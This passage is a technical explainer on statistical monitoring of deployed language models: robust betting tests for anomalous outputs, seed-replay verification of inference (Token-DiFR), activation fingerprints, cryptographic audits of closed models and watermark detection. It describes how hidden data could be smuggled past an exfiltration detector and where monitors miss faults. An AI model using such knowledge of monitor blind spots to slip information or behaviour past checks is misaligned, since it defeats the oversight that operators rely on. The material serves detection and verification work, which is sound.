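The worst-case probabilities must add up to 1 on each side, and this fixes the constants:

(1 − ε) × [P₀(ratio < c″) + P₁(ratio ≥ c″)/c″] = 1

(1 − ε) × [P₁(ratio > c′) + c′ × P₀(ratio ≤ c′)] = 1

Take the feature that occurs in 10% of normal outputs and 50% of anomalous ones, and let ε be 0.05. In the worst case for the null, every output from the unknown source has the feature, so its frequency is 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%. In the worst case for the alternative, none of them has it, so the frequency is 0.95 × 50% = 47.5%. An output with the feature now multiplies the money by 47.5/14.5, or about 3.28, instead of 5. An output without the feature multiplies it by 52.5/85.5, or about 0.61, instead of 0.56.

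Protection against contamination slows detection. If half of all outputs have the feature, the old bets typically increase the money by 67% per output and the new ones by 42%, so reaching evidence of 1,000 takes about 20 anomalous outputs instead of 14.

The feature has only two values, so clipping changes both payoffs. When there are many possible outputs, most ratios usually lie between c′ and c″, and the test clips only the extreme ones. No fair bet can pay more than 1/ε on any output, because the unknown source might produce that output every time. Saha and Ramdas show that c″ is at most 1/ε − 1, so with ε = 1%, the garbled string can multiply the money by at most 99. An alarm at α = 1% requires 100 dollars, so the string can't set it off on the first bet.

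Huber proved that, among all contaminated normal distributions, the one in his worst-case pair gives the clipped test its highest false-alarm rate, and that, among all contaminated anomalous distributions, the one in the pair gives it its highest miss rate. He did not explain how to set the alarm threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate.

### Covering every distribution within ε

Contamination only adds outputs from an outside source, but a model can also be wrong because it gives some outputs too much probability. A TV ball, the set of all distributions within a TV distance of ε from the model, covers both kinds of error. In the running example with ε = 0.05, contamination can raise the normal frequency to 14.5%, while the TV ball allows up to 15%. At 15%, the clipped bet returns an average of 0.15 × 3.28 + 0.85 × 0.61, or about 1.01 dollars per dollar bet. This is slightly more than a fair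 bet allows, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

Saha and Ramdas fix this by dividing the payoffs by the largest average return that any distribution in the ball could give. Moving a probability of ε from the lowest payoff to the highest adds (c″ − c′)ε to the average, so the divisor is

average clipped ratio under P₀ + (c″ − c′)ε.

Here this is 0.880 + 0.133 = 1.013, and the payoffs become 3.23 and 0.61. These bets are fair or unfavourable to the bettor under every distribution in the ball, so Ville's inequality applies again.

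No such test is possible once ε reaches half the TV between P₀ and P₁, which is 0.2 in the running example. With contamination alone, the hypotheses don't overlap until ε reaches 2/7, or about 0.29. The test loses power well before either limit. With a TV ball of ε = 0.15, it takes about 50 anomalous outputs to reach evidence of 1,000.

The guarantee also covers deviations that change over time. Given the earlier outputs, the distribution of each new output may lie anywhere within ε of the model, and the deviation may depend on those earlier outputs. For example, an adversary could raise the feature's frequency to 15% after some histories and lower it to 5% after others. Each bet would still be fair or worse, so Ville's inequality would still apply. However, the deviation must stay within ε at every step, not just on average. A scheduled test that replaces all outputs for one hour a month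 would violate this assumption during that hour.

Saha and Ramdas also prove a bound on how much slower their test gathers evidence than the best possible one. The bound becomes tight as ε approaches zero, but at ε = 0.05 in the running example it allows a loss larger than the entire growth rate, so it gives no information. Direct calculation shows a much smaller loss. Against the least detectable anomaly in the enlarged alternative, which has a frequency of 45%, their bets increase the money by about 28.7% per output, compared with 29.0% for the best possible bets.

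### When normal behaviour is already a set

The operator may have a whole set of normal models even before allowing for error. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan proposed a simple method for this case in *Universal Inference* (2019). They split the outputs into two parts. The first part serves to estimate what the anomalous distribution might be. On the second part, they compute

probability of the data under the estimate / highest probability of the data under any normal model,

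and reject the null when this ratio exceeds 1/α.

The ratio is an e-value because the estimate doesn't depend on the second part of the data. Dividing by the probability under the true normal model would therefore give an ordinary likelihood ratio, with an average of 1. The method instead divides by the highest probability under any normal model, which is at least as large, so the average is at most 1. The proof doesn't require large samples or a particular shape for the set of models.

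Suppose the normal frequency of the feature is between 8% and 12%, and the operator does not know the anomalous frequency. If 9 of the first 20 outputs have the feature, the operator estimates the anomalous frequency as 45%. If 10 of the next 20 have it, the best-fitting normal frequency for those 20 is 12%. The likelihood ratio of 45% to 12% on those outputs is (0.45/0.12)¹⁰ × (0.55/0.88)¹⁰, or about 5,000, far above the 100 needed at α = 1%.

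The first 20 outputs contribute no evidence of their own, and *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) cautions that it isn't obvious whether the test can achieve competitive power. *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) states that the test remains valid and becomes more powerful if it rejects when the ratio exceeds U/α, where U is a random number between 0 and 1. However, two auditors with the same data can then reach different verdicts.

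If the anomalous distribution P₁ is known, the reverse information projection gives a better bet. It is the normal model P\* that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p₁/p\*) over anomalous outputs. The payoff is p₁/p\*. When the normal frequency lies between 8% and 12% and the anomalous one is 50%, P\* is the model with a frequency of 12%, so the projection gives the bet already used for that null.

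The bet built from P\* is fair under every normal model. To see why, suppose another normal distribution P made the bet profitable, and mix a small share t of P into P\*. As t increases from 0, the divergence from P₁ initially changes at the rate 1 − (average payoff under P), which is negative. The mixture would therefore be closer to P₁ than P\* is, contradicting the choice of P\* as the closest normal model. This argument requires mixtures of normal models to count as normal too. Saha and Ramdas cite a later generalization that drops this requirement and always yields an e-value, called the numeraire, with the highest growth rate of any e-value against P₁. They based their robust test on the numeraire because it is always at least as powerful as universal inference.

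Clipping p₁/p\* as before adds protection against model error. The divisor then becomes the largest average clipped ratio under any model in the set, plus (c″ − c′)ε. The table shows the effect in the running example when exactly half of the incoming outputs have the feature.

| What counts as normal | Payoff with feature | Payoff without | Outputs to reach evidence of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of exactly 10% | 5 | 0.56 | 14 |
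| Frequency of 8–12% | 4.17 | 0.57 | 16 |
| 10%, with up to 5% contamination | 3.28 | 0.61 | 20 |
| 10%, within a TV of 0.05 | 3.23 | 0.61 | 21 |
| 8–12%, within a TV of 0.05 | 2.86 | 0.62 | 24 |

If P₁ is also unknown, Saha and Ramdas estimate it from past outputs before each new bet. A few extreme values must not distort the estimate, so they used the median in their simulations.

Those simulations use numbers from bell curves. In the basic one, normal data have mean 0 and anomalous data have mean 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of the data are contamination from a distribution that often produces enormous values. On normal data, the money did not grow in the robust tests but fluctuated wildly in the plain ones. On anomalous data, evidence grew steadily in the robust tests, and faster for smaller ε. It grew almost as fast when the anomalous mean was estimated as when it was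 known. On uncontaminated data, the robust tests were slower than the plain ones, but the gap narrowed as ε shrank.

Each result averages only ten runs, which is too few to check a false-alarm rate of a few percent, so the evidence for that rate comes from the proof. The simulations also don't include cases where the real contamination exceeds the ε that the test assumed.

### Sets of allowed next steps

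In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) replace a single ε with a tolerance that depends on what has happened so far. Their model assigns each history a set of allowed distributions for the next observation, and the null hypothesis is that the true distribution always lies in the current set. They tested the method on Markov chains, in which a system moves at random from state to state, and on grids in which a simulated agent moves around, but not on language models.

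Their running example has an agent that moves left or right along a line. According to the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, and otherwise the agent slips the other way. In reality a wind pushes the agent to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. When the agent tries to go right, the monitor can place a bet that pays 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip. The bet is most profitable when success is as likely as the model allows, and even then its average return is

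0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995.

The bet is therefore fair under the whole set. If the agent always goes right, the monitor reaches 20 dollars, enough for an alarm at α = 5%, after about 67 steps. The reverse information projection, with payoffs of 0.95/0.85 (about 1.12) and 0.05/0.15 (about 0.33), takes about 59 steps.

A bet can have a high average return and still be a bad one. A bet that pays 1/0.85 dollars per dollar for a success and nothing for a slip is also fair under the model, and in the wind it returns 1.12 dollars per dollar on average. But the first slip leaves the monitor with no money, so it can never raise an alarm after that.

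For composite nulls in general, a detector can sometimes outperform betting. Kurečka and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when every set of allowed distributions is a polytope, meaning the set of all mixtures of finitely many distributions. In that case, for any detector whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, there is a betting monitor with the same guarantee that raises its alarm no later on any history the model allows. Upper and lower limits on the probability of each outcome always define a polytope, so the theorem covers the most common way of specifying uncertainty.

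The theorem also assumes that the environment may choose a different allowed distribution after every history. It doesn't cover a null in which one unknown distribution stays fixed. An operator who tests such a null as if the distribution could change each time keeps the false-alarm guarantee but may lose power.

The theorem doesn't specify which bets to place, and the choice greatly affects how many steps a monitor needs. Kurečka and colleagues compared several monitors on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that tries to go left 90% of the time. A monitor given the wind in advance would need about 130 steps. One that learned the probabilities separately for each cell and move took about 2,100, because it had to learn the wind's effect again in every cell. A monitor that scored how well the model predicted each step, ignoring direction, took about 1,200. One that used the agent's coordinates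 took about 350.

The score-based monitor can also miss the wind, however long the agent walks. If the agent tries to go left and right equally often, the success rates of 95% and 55% average to 75%, exactly what the model predicts.

Their own method runs 300 sets of bets in parallel, each with randomly chosen parameters, and adds up the money. Any set that does well soon dominates the total, so the method needs no separate learning step. They tested it on 925 combinations of an environment, an error in the model and a width for the allowed sets, across 23 environments. They ran each combination 300 times for 10,000 steps, with α = 5%.

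- In 148 combinations the environment really did fit the model, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every one.
- Among about 210,000 runs with a wrong model in which a reference monitor that knew the truth raised an alarm, the new method missed 5.0%. The score-based monitor missed 15.8%, and the one that learned each state separately missed 21.5%.
- On the grids, giving the new method the agent's coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which it raised an alarm.

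The mathematics requires only a finite list of possible next observations, so it would apply to a language model that picks one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. To use it, someone would have to justify limits on the probability of each token after every possible text. Kurečka and colleagues obtained their allowed sets by widening known probabilities by 5% or 10%, which is adequate for an experiment but doesn't justify the limits for a deployed system.

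### The price of tolerance when the anomaly is unknown

The robust tests in the table need only about 20 outputs because they are designed to detect a particular anomaly. Tolerating error in the estimate of normal behaviour requires far more outputs when the detector has to catch any distribution that is far from normal.

Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out how much more expensive. They consider outputs with d possible values and a known reference distribution. The detector must accept any source within a distance ε₁ of the reference, reject any source at a distance of at least ε₂, and be right with high probability in both cases. Up to constant factors, the number of independent samples it needs is at least

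√d/ε₂² + (d/log d) × max(r, r²), where r = ε₁/ε₂².

The paper's method comes within a factor of log d of this bound. With no tolerance, ε₁ and r are zero and only the first term remains, so the number of samples needed grows like √d. If ε₁ is a fixed fraction of ε₂, such as half, the number grows like d/log d.

For d = 100,000, roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary, √d is about 316 and d/log d is about 8,700, or 27 times as many. These figures omit the constants and the dependence on the distances, so they show only how the two sample sizes scale. They also apply to one token drawn repeatedly after the same text, whereas the number of possible whole answers is vastly larger.

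Counting repeated values shows why a tolerant detector needs more samples. Suppose the reference gives all 100,000 values the same probability. A sample of 316 contains about half a pair of matching values on average. If the source uses only half of the values (a TV distance of 0.5), the average rises to one pair. A detector with no tolerance can pick up this excess from a modest multiple of √d samples, where d is the number of possible values. Now suppose the source is normal except that 5% of its outputs are one particular value. The TV distance is only about 0.05, but the sample contains about 125 matching pairs on average. A tolerant detector therefore can't rely on counting matches, because a small harmless deviation can produce many more of them than a large one. It has to estimate how far apart the distributions are, which takes nearly d samples.

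Canonne and colleagues show that a test can allow a very small tolerance ε₁, up to the smaller of 1/√d and ε₂/d^(1/4), without changing how the required sample size scales. For d = 100,000 and ε₂ = 0.2, that limit is about 0.003, again ignoring constants. Their method doesn't need ε₁ as an input. Given a sample and a target ε₂, it tolerates about as much error as the sample size permits.

The number of samples needed also depends on the shape of the reference distribution. Canonne and colleagues give a second formula that counts the values left after discarding the rarest ones, up to a total probability of about ε₂. After many texts, a language model puts almost all its probability on a few tokens, so testing its next token there should take far fewer samples than the vocabulary size suggests.

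### Where ε could come from

A tester can't estimate ε, the share of contamination, from the outputs being tested when the contamination may come from any source, as Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) point out in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*. For example, a source that happens to imitate normal outputs could supply 20% of the data and be undetectable.

They offer a test that doesn't need ε. It finds the event whose probability differs most between the normal and anomalous models, and checks which model's prediction is closer to the observed frequency. In the running example it raises an alarm if more than 30% of outputs have the feature. One wild output can change the frequency in a batch of n by at most 1/n, so it can't dominate the result. As long as the TV between the models is greater than 2ε, the worst-case false-alarm and miss rates add up to at most

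4 × exp(−n(TV − 2ε)²/2).

With ε = 0.05, this formula requires 134 outputs to bring the total below 1%, though a direct calculation shows that 55 are enough. The operator can run the test without knowing ε, but needs ε to know how often the test will be wrong.

If ε is too small, the chance of a false alarm can exceed α. The monitor from the table assumes a normal frequency of 10%, with a TV tolerance of 0.05 and α = 1%. If the real normal frequency is 20%, outside the tolerated range, the chance of ever raising a false alarm can rise to about 6%. At 25% it can reach 26%, and above 30% a false alarm is eventually certain. If ε is too large, the detector can miss small faults. Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and a test with ε = 0.05 would have counted the resulting outputs as normal by definition.

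A system's design sometimes limits the contamination. If an operator sends at most 2% of requests to an experimental version of the model, the outputs fit Huber's contamination setup with ε = 0.02, whatever the experimental version does. This holds only if the rest of the traffic matches the model exactly, so 0.02 is the minimum value for ε.

An operator can also measure normal behaviour from outputs known to be normal. Comparing whole distributions is infeasible for long answers, for the same reasons that tolerant testing needs so many samples. But for a single yes-or-no feature, the TV distance is just the difference between two frequencies. If 100 of 1,000 trusted outputs have the feature, the true frequency is within about 2.4 percentage points of 10% with 99% confidence. An operator who then sets ε = 0.024 and α = 1% has a total false-alarm probability of about 2%, because either the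 interval or the monitor may be wrong. Testing only this feature misses anomalies that leave its frequency unchanged, and the measurement doesn't account for later changes in what users ask.

An auditor who can't defend any one value of ε can report how large the model error could be before the alarm stops. The auditor runs the test with ε near zero, raises ε in small steps, and stops at the first value that gives no alarm. In the running example with α = 1%, if 20 out of 40 outputs have the feature, the alarm persists until ε reaches about 0.167. Either the normal model is wrong by more than that, or the system is not behaving normally. The auditor overstates the distance only if the test also raises a false alarm at the true distance, which happens with probability at most 1%. Someone who knows the system can then judge whether the normal frequency could plausibly be as high as 27%.

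## Checking outputs with recorded random seeds and secret keys

The tests so far compare an output with the whole range of outputs a working system might produce. A verifier with the weights and the recorded seed can narrow that range to nearly a single output. A secret watermark key lets a verifier test whether the key influenced a text, even without the weights or the prompt.

### Gumbel-Max sampling

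At each position in a text, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The logit is the logarithm of the token's probability, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens. Many serving programs, including vLLM, then pick a token by Gumbel-Max sampling. They add random noise to each logit ℓᵢ and take the token with the highest total:

token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ, where gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ).

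Here T is the sampling temperature and each uᵢ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

This method picks each token with the right probability, as the case T = 1 shows. Let pᵢ be the probability of token i. The token with the largest total is also the one with the smallest value of (−log uᵢ)/pᵢ. This value behaves like the time until a random alarm clock rings, where clock i rings at an average rate of pᵢ. The method therefore picks the token whose clock rings first, which is token i with probability pᵢ. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the first token's clock rings first 60% of the time.

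A seed determines every uᵢ, so anyone with the seed and the exact logits can compute which token wins. Rounding errors change the logits slightly but seldom change the winner. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and rounding shifts the difference between their logits by 0.01. The first token's probability then changes by about 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0024. Because the noise is the same in both runs, the winner changes in that same share of draws, or roughly one in 400. A verifier without the seed would have to notice that a token appears 60.24% of the time instead of 60%.

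Fixing the model, software and hardware can eliminate rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues cite work showing that suitable software then produces identical results on every run, so a verifier can check for equality. They expect statistical tests to remain necessary because providers use different chips and programs.

### Replaying an answer with Token-DiFR

Token-DiFR, the seed-based method of Karvonen and colleagues, works as follows:

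1. The provider returns an answer along with its seed and sampling settings.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole answer through a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the logits at every position, so this is several times faster than generating the answer again.
3. At each position, the verifier regenerates the noise and finds the token that should have won.
4. The score for that position is the expected token's total minus the claimed token's total. It is zero if the two tokens match.
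5. The verifier caps very large scores, averages the scores over a batch of tokens, and compares the average with those from trusted runs.

Suppose two tokens have log-probabilities of −0.51 and −0.92, and the seeded noise adds 0.2 to the first and 1.5 to the second. The totals are −0.31 and 0.58, so the sampler should choose the second token. If the provider claims the first, the score is the difference between the totals, about 0.9, which is much larger than a typical rounding error.

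In step 2, the verifier uses the provider's own text as the context for each token. If it generated a fresh answer instead, one harmless mismatch would change the context of every later token, and the two answers would soon diverge.

The cap in step 5 is needed because top-k and top-p filters exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. A rounding error can put a token just inside the provider's filter and just outside the verifier's, which makes the raw score infinite. Like Huber's clipped likelihood ratio, the cap keeps a single odd token from deciding the result, but it also weakens the test against rare, severe faults. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the sampler choose at random between the two most probable tokens 1% of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average capped score didn't reveal this bug, but a statistic that used only the largest 0.01% of scores separated buggy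 from honest batches perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues report that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization from 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms. They also report an AUC restricted to false-alarm rates below 1%, which for Qwen3-30B-A3B is 0.977 at 300 tokens. With 100 tokens, the ordinary AUC is still 0.978, but the restricted one is 0.79. If they rescaled the restricted AUC in the usual way, the average power at those thresholds is about 95% with 300 tokens and under 60% with 100.

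Each batch in these experiments consisted of tokens drawn at random from a large pool of answers. Three hundred consecutive tokens from one answer may contain less information, since their scores can depend on each other.

At temperature zero, sampling adds no random noise, so a verifier needs no seed and can check any provider of a model with public weights. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts each. The scores for Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with the precision each company advertised. The other three services deviated more, and two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider could run the right model only for requests at temperature zero, so this check doesn't cover ordinary traffic.

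### The threshold comes from trusted runs

No theorem gives the distribution of the average score for an honest provider, so Karvonen and colleagues estimate it from runs they trust. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on which runs they include. The table shows how much this choice matters for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the verifier uses a single H200. The H200 is a recent Nvidia chip, and the A100 is an older one. The last column shows the tokens that the verifier's filter excludes from the average score.

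| Provider's set-up | Matching tokens | Average score | Excluded tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: one H200 | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| Honest: four H200s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.11% |
| Honest: four A100s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.12% |
| Honest: one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.11% |
| Honest: one H200, HuggingFace software | 95% | 0.06 | 0.24% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.40% |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 96% | 0.02 | 0.40% |
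| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 1.14% |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 0.27 | 0.01% |

The output with the wrong temperature matches the verifier's expectation more often than honest output from a single A100 does, so the standard score misses the temperature error once the verifier accepts A100 runs as normal. At false-alarm rates below 1%, the score then detects this error no better than chance, even with 10,000 tokens, though it still easily detects 4-bit weights and wrong seeds. Pooling different chips made almost no difference for the two smaller models in the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

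Pooling also weakens the false-alarm guarantee for individual providers. Suppose a quarter of the trusted batches come from single A100s, and the verifier sets the threshold so that 1% of all trusted batches exceed it. If all the batches above the threshold come from single A100s, an honest provider that uses only single A100s will have a false-alarm rate of 4%. To keep the rate at 1% for every set-up, the verifier has to compute a threshold for each one and use the highest. The conformal guarantee could apply to each set-up separately, but only if new honest batches are exchangeable with the trusted ones, and it doesn't cover chips that the verifier never tested.

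Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for practical use. The verifier takes one reference set-up, introduces a small deliberate error, such as storing intermediate results in 8 bits, and flags any provider that deviates from the reference more than this error does. The verifier therefore decides how much deviation to accept instead of making a claim about which deviations are honest.

### Limiting how much information can leave undetected

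*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to detect the theft of a model's weights. An attacker who has taken over a company's servers might try to smuggle the weights out by hiding information in ordinary-looking answers. The researchers study how much information an attacker could get past a detector by any method.

They formalize this as a game. A random string of n bits stands for the stolen data. The attacker knows the string and the seed, and writes an answer. A detector sees the seed and the answer, and either flags the answer or lets it through. An accomplice then reads the answer and tries to name the string. The detector is secure at levels α and ε if, for every seed, it flags honest answers with probability at most α, and if no attacker succeeds with probability greater than 1/2ⁿ + ε, where 1/2ⁿ is the chance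 that a blind guess is right.

Suppose the detector lets through only S different answers for a given seed. The accomplice's guess depends on the answer, so there are at most S different guesses, and at most S of the 2ⁿ possible strings can be recovered. An answer can therefore carry at most log₂ S bits undetected.

The same count works token by token. If the detector would accept Aₜ different tokens at position t, the answer can carry at most the sum of log₂ Aₜ bits over all positions. Positions with only one acceptable token contribute nothing. As a rough approximation, Rinberg and colleagues assume two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else. This gives about 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits for a free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

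For Qwen3-30B-A3B, undetected answers can reportedly carry less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked traffic could. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days if it would otherwise take about a day.

The false-alarm rate for this result is unclear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives it as 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The results section plots leakage against false alarms, but its text doesn't state which figure is right. If the rate applies to single tokens, an honest 500-token answer would contain five false alarms on average at 1%, while at 0.01% one in twenty such answers would contain one.

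Rinberg and colleagues found that about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B received the worst possible replay score, so a false-alarm rate of 0.01% is hard to reach with that score alone. They therefore also look at how highly the model ranked each token. A low-scoring token counts as "suspicious" if it is among, say, the eight highest-ranked, and as "dangerous" otherwise. A suspicious token can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The headline plot allows up to 0.5% of tokens to be suspicious, so a false-alarm rate of 0.01% is plausible only if it counts dangerous tokens alone.

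Rinberg and colleagues' general theorem doesn't help with false alarms either. For a vocabulary of size V, an answer of L tokens and a threshold of τ bits per token, it limits the false-alarm rate to (V/2^τ)^L. This is below 1 only when τ is greater than log₂ V, and a threshold that high lets each token carry as much information as a completely free choice. The useful figures for both false alarms and leakage therefore come from measurements on 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. In the game, however, the attacker can choose prompts that leave more positions open, and the researchers acknowledge that how much this would help is an open empirical question.

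The limit also depends on the security of the surrounding system:

- The verification server runs the correct code.
- A log that nobody can alter records every prompt, answer and seed.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the verifier will replay.
- Answers are the only way for data to leave.
- The seeds come from a source that the attacker can't influence. Here the paper is inconsistent, because the main text lets outside attackers choose seeds and an appendix rules this out.

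The verifier can replay a random sample of the traffic instead of all of it. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a sample of about 460 contains at least one of them with 99% probability, although the detector still has to recognize it.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Other methods check the numbers inside the model rather than the choice of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues describe a 2025 method called TOPLOC, in which the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations (the intermediate numbers a neural network computes) in the model's last hidden layer. The verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the activations. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small deviations such as quantization.

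The paper's own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection that both sides generate from a shared seed. The projection turns several thousand activations into a handful of numbers. The provider sends these numbers, and the verifier measures their distance from the ones it computed itself. Random projections approximately preserve distances, so a large difference in activations usually remains visible. For the same accuracy, the method needs 25–75% less data than TOPLOC.

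Comparing activations exposes a wrong model from far fewer tokens than comparing the tokens themselves, because activations differ slightly even when both models choose the same token. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens. Its AUC was above 0.999 overall and 0.985 when restricted to false-alarm rates below 1%.

But a matching fingerprint shows only that someone ran the right model over the text, not that the model generated it. In the same experiments, 16 tokens of activations were no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed or temperature at false-alarm rates below 1%. Fingerprints do make it pointless for a provider to save money by using a cheaper model, because the provider would still have to run the advertised one to produce them. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the two methods when a verifier needs the highest confidence.

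### Auditing a model with secret weights

Replay and fingerprints both require the verifier to have the weights, so customers can't use them on closed models. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider do the replay and prove cryptographically that it did so correctly. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, which reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the provider from swapping them later. An auditor then sends requests that look like an ordinary customer's and asks for proofs after receiving the answers.

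Each proof concerns the distance between the logits the provider used and those the sealed model would give at full precision for the same token sequence. Rounding produces a stable pattern of small distances, while a substituted model or lower precision produces larger ones. The method also covers billing customers for hidden reasoning tokens that the model never generated, a type of fraud that leaves no trace in the text.

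Proofs are too slow to run on every request. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues therefore audit a small random sample. They assume that a dishonest provider has to cheat on at least 10% of requests to make it worthwhile, and that it can't tell the auditor from other customers. Suppose the test catches only 1% of the dishonest answers it checks and never flags an honest one. Each audit then catches the provider with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of catching it at least once is

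log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000.

This calculation depends on a false-alarm rate of almost zero. Over 3,000 audits, an honest provider would have about a 3% chance of at least one false alarm if the rate per request were 0.001%. The chance would be 26% at a rate of 0.01% and 95% at 0.1%, the same as for the dishonest provider.

Confirming a false-alarm rate of 0.001% with 95% confidence again takes about 300,000 honest outputs, in this case with no false alarms. A test on a few thousand requests can't establish a rate that low directly, so the figure has to come from extrapolating the distribution of distances beyond those observed.

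The auditor can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate by requiring several flagged requests before rejecting a provider. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per request, 6,000 audits and rejection at three flags, an honest provider has about a 2% chance of being rejected and a dishonest one about 96%. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but they may occur together if one unusual chip causes them.

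### Watermark keys

A watermark puts evidence of a text's origin in the text itself. The provider uses a secret key and the preceding text to compute the random numbers for sampling, so anyone with the key can recompute them later from the text alone. Wang and Li (2026) report in *ByteMark* that Gemini and Claude already use watermarks based on the choice of tokens.

In the Gumbel-Max version, the key assigns each token in the vocabulary a number u between 0 and 1. As before, the provider picks the token with the smallest value of (−log u)/p, where p is the token's probability. This favours tokens with u close to 1, so marked text contains more of them than chance would produce. The detector uses the key to look up R, the value of u for each token in the text. It doesn't need the model, the prompt or the token probabilities.

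For a watermark detector, the null hypothesis is that the text was written without the key. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (Ma, 2026) proves that R, the number the key assigns to the chosen token, is then uniform between 0 and 1. The key assigns uniform numbers to all tokens, and the writer picks a token without knowing them, so the chosen token's number is still uniform. This holds for any writer, language or subject, so R has a single known distribution under the null even though nobody knows the distribution of human writing.

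The usual score is the sum of −log(1 − R) over the tokens in the text. If R is uniform, each term follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the sum of n independent terms follows a Gamma distribution with shape parameter n. For example, if a text has five tokens with R values of 0.90, 0.95, 0.60, 0.99 and 0.80, the terms are 2.30, 3.00, 0.92, 4.61 and 1.61, which add up to 12.4. Five-token texts written without the key score above 11.6 only 1% of the time, so the detector flags this text at α = 1%. Its p-value is about 0.6%. The calculation doesn't need a calibration set, and its p-values are valid even when they are as small as one in a billion.

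The power does depend on the text. When the next token is one of two equally likely options, R is the larger of two uniform numbers, and the average term rises from 1 to 1.5. With ten equally likely options, it rises to 2.93. When only one token is possible, R is uniform, as in unmarked text, and the token provides no evidence.

The known null also makes betting simple, because any payoff function of R that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1 is a fair bet. A payoff of 2R is the likelihood ratio for a choice between two equally likely tokens, and it turns one dollar into about 13 in the example. This is well short of the 100 dollars required at α = 1%, a threshold set high enough to allow checking after every token. Ma averages such bets over many assumptions about the token probabilities. In simulations across several alternatives and text lengths, the best of these mixtures had a miss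 rate at most 0.8 percentage points above that of the best rule tested, while a simpler mixture was up to 9.6 points worse. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if all these assumptions about marked text are wrong. Ma cautions that it is proven only for the exact formulas, not for the implementation, which approximates some of them by interpolation.

### Repeated phrases

The Gamma distribution requires a fresh random number for each token, but a watermark usually computes the numbers from the key and the last few tokens, so a repeated phrase repeats its numbers. Suppose a list of 50 tokens consists of the same five context-token pairs, ten times each. The total score is then ten times the sum of five independent terms, which varies far more than the sum of fifty independent terms. The threshold for 50 independent tokens at α = 1% is 67.9, and unmarked text of this kind exceeds it about 19%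 of the time.

Wang and Li count each combination of context and next symbol only once, as some earlier detectors do. ByteMark works on bytes, the units in which computers store text, so one detector can check the output of models that split text into tokens differently. The key assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a context and a next byte, and a participating model favours tokens whose bytes have high numbers. For unmarked text, Wang and Li prove that the numbers of the m distinct pairs are independent and uniform, which gives an exact threshold for every m. They use the standardized score

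z = √(12m) × (average number − 0.5).

With 300 distinct pairs and an average of 0.54, z is 2.4, just above the threshold of about 2.33 for α = 1%.

The proof treats the text as fixed and the key as random, but in practice operators use one key for many texts. The 1% rate is therefore an average over keys, just as a conformal false-alarm rate is an average over calibration sets. Under a particular key, a common phrase may happen to have high numbers, which raise the score of every document that contains it. Depending on the key, a standard legal notice might trigger a false alarm every time or never. In their main experiments, Wang and Li set the thresholds from human-written texts rather than from the theorem. An operator can do the same for the actual key, but then needs a calibration set that resembles the texts to be tested.

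Ma mentions that the null can also fail because of rules for skipping some tokens, accidental collisions between keys, or imperfections in the function that turns the key into numbers.

### Testing marked text for tampering

Suppose a provider marks all its answers, and a customer wants to know whether someone altered one in transit. The null hypothesis is that the marked text is intact, and a low score is evidence against it. If an editor replaces a token without knowing the key, the new token's R is uniform, which lowers the average score.

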